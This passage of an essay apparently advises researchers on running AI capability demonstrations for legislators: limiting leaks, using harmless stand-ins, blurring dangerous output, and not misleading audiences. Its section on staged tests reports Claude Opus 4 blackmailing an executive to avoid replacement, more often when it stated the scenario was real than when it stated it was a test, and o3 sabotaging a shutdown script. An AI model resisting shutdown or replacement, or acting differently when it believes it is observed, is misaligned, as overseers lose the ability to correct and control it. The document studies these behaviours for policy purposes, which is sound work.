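| Measured result without the method | A success rate and a trend | Confidence that an attempt could succeed | A number is easy to forget |
| Tabletop exercise | Having to make decisions in a crisis | The scenario | It is not evidence that the capability exists |

Private briefings are less secure than they seem. As with Conjecture's secret projects, each additional person makes a leak more likely, and two dozen briefings with five guests each would involve 120 people. Politicians have a particular reason to talk about a frightening demonstration, because it makes a good story and talking about it shows voters that they take the subject seriously. Demonstrators should therefore choose content that would do little harm if the press reported it.

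The best way to show a dangerous capability is usually with a harmless stand-in. A demonstrator could ask a model to plan the production of a harmless microbe instead of a pathogen, and have an independent biologist confirm that the two tasks require similar skills. The choice of target also matters. A page by the student group MIT AI Alignment offers recordings of AI voice calls, including a demonstration of attacks on emergency lines, and outlines the stages from collecting business data to placing calls. A call to a volunteer's imaginary restaurant would have shown the same technology without suggesting such a damaging target.

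Blurring is appropriate when only a real answer will convince the audience. Software can sometimes recover blurred or pixelated text, so the demonstrator should replace the dangerous words before recording. Newspapers also leave out dangerous details. In a New York Times investigation quoted in *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a chatbot explained how to make an "infamous pathogen" resist treatment and found a weakness in a large transit system. The quoted passage doesn't name the pathogen or the transit system. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) adds that the microbiologist David Relman, who ran the test, was chilled by ideas the chatbot offered unprompted. Readers can understand Relman's alarm without the details, though they still learn that transit systems are a possible target.

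Officials who already accept the danger may need only a measurement of the capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that companies and countries may all benefit from hearing that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. A tabletop exercise works better when officials accept the danger but have no plan for it. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran one on the misuse of AI in biology, and the participants' discussions led to proposals for safeguards.

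### Whether staged demonstrations mislead

A legislator who sees a staged demonstration may conclude that AI systems behave this way in ordinary use. In the best-known example, a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left it few ways to protect itself other than blackmail. *Agentic misalignment* states that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that this was a test.

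Small details of the setup can matter just as much. Palisade Research, a California nonprofit that builds demonstrations for policymakers, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and still found some that resisted shutdown. Officials who heard only about the first result would not have known that researchers disagreed about what it meant.

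*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) supports the objection more broadly. It concludes that existing evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", largely because the warning signs often come from artificial settings that may not resemble real use. But it explains that this judgement is about the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is unlikely.

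Defenders of staged tests can reasonably reply that an unrealistic scenario still shows whether a model can behave dangerously, just as an unrealistic load shows an engineer whether a bridge can fail. Developers don't want a model to blackmail anyone, even in a contrived situation, and waiting for a natural example could mean waiting until someone is harmed. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that AI agents can cause serious trouble in unscripted situations. These reasons justify staging a test, but not leaving the audience with a false idea of how often the behaviour occurs. One commenter on the vividness experiment argued that increasing concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

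Demonstrations of biological capabilities can mislead in another way, because few legislators can tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. TIME's reporter admitted having no way to check CivAI's recipe. An independent expert's opinion therefore matters more than the text on the screen. A demonstrator who exaggerates may get a quick reaction, but officials who later discover the exaggeration will have a reason to ignore the next warning.

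### Preparing a demonstration for a legislator

1. **Decide what the legislator should do afterwards.** Bring a specific request, such as funding for an evaluation team or a vote on a particular clause. Garbarino was convinced and still did not know what to do.
2. **Look for a real incident that makes the same point.** If the public already knows about one, describing it adds little hazard and nobody can dismiss it as staged.
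3. **Consider whether a fact sheet would be enough.** Offer a measured result and a short explanation first, and demonstrate only if the official doubts them or needs to see the capability to understand it.
4. **Choose the least dangerous task that supports the claim.** Use an invented target, and avoid a method that works on a model anyone can download.
5. **Ask two outsiders to review the plan.** One should check that it is accurate, and the other should list everything an attacker could learn from it. If it relies on a flaw in a company's safeguards, tell the company first.
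6. **Run it many times and keep the failures.** Show the success rate beside that of an older model, or of a person using a search engine, so that the audience can see what the AI adds.
7. **Control what can appear on the screen.** Remove dangerous output in advance, and do not let guests type whatever they like into a model without safeguards.
8. **Write the public account before the meeting.** Agree with the legislator's office on what everyone may tell reporters, and cancel the demonstration if a full leak would do more harm than the meeting could justify.
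9. **Explain what is staged before showing it.** Say which parts are artificial, how often the result occurs and whether anyone has seen it in real use. Finish with a defence that works, as Anthropic did when Mythos repaired the flaw it had exploited.
10. **Follow up after a month and again after a year.** Record what the legislator did, compare it with what similar offices did without a demonstration, and ask AI developers whether related requests have increased.
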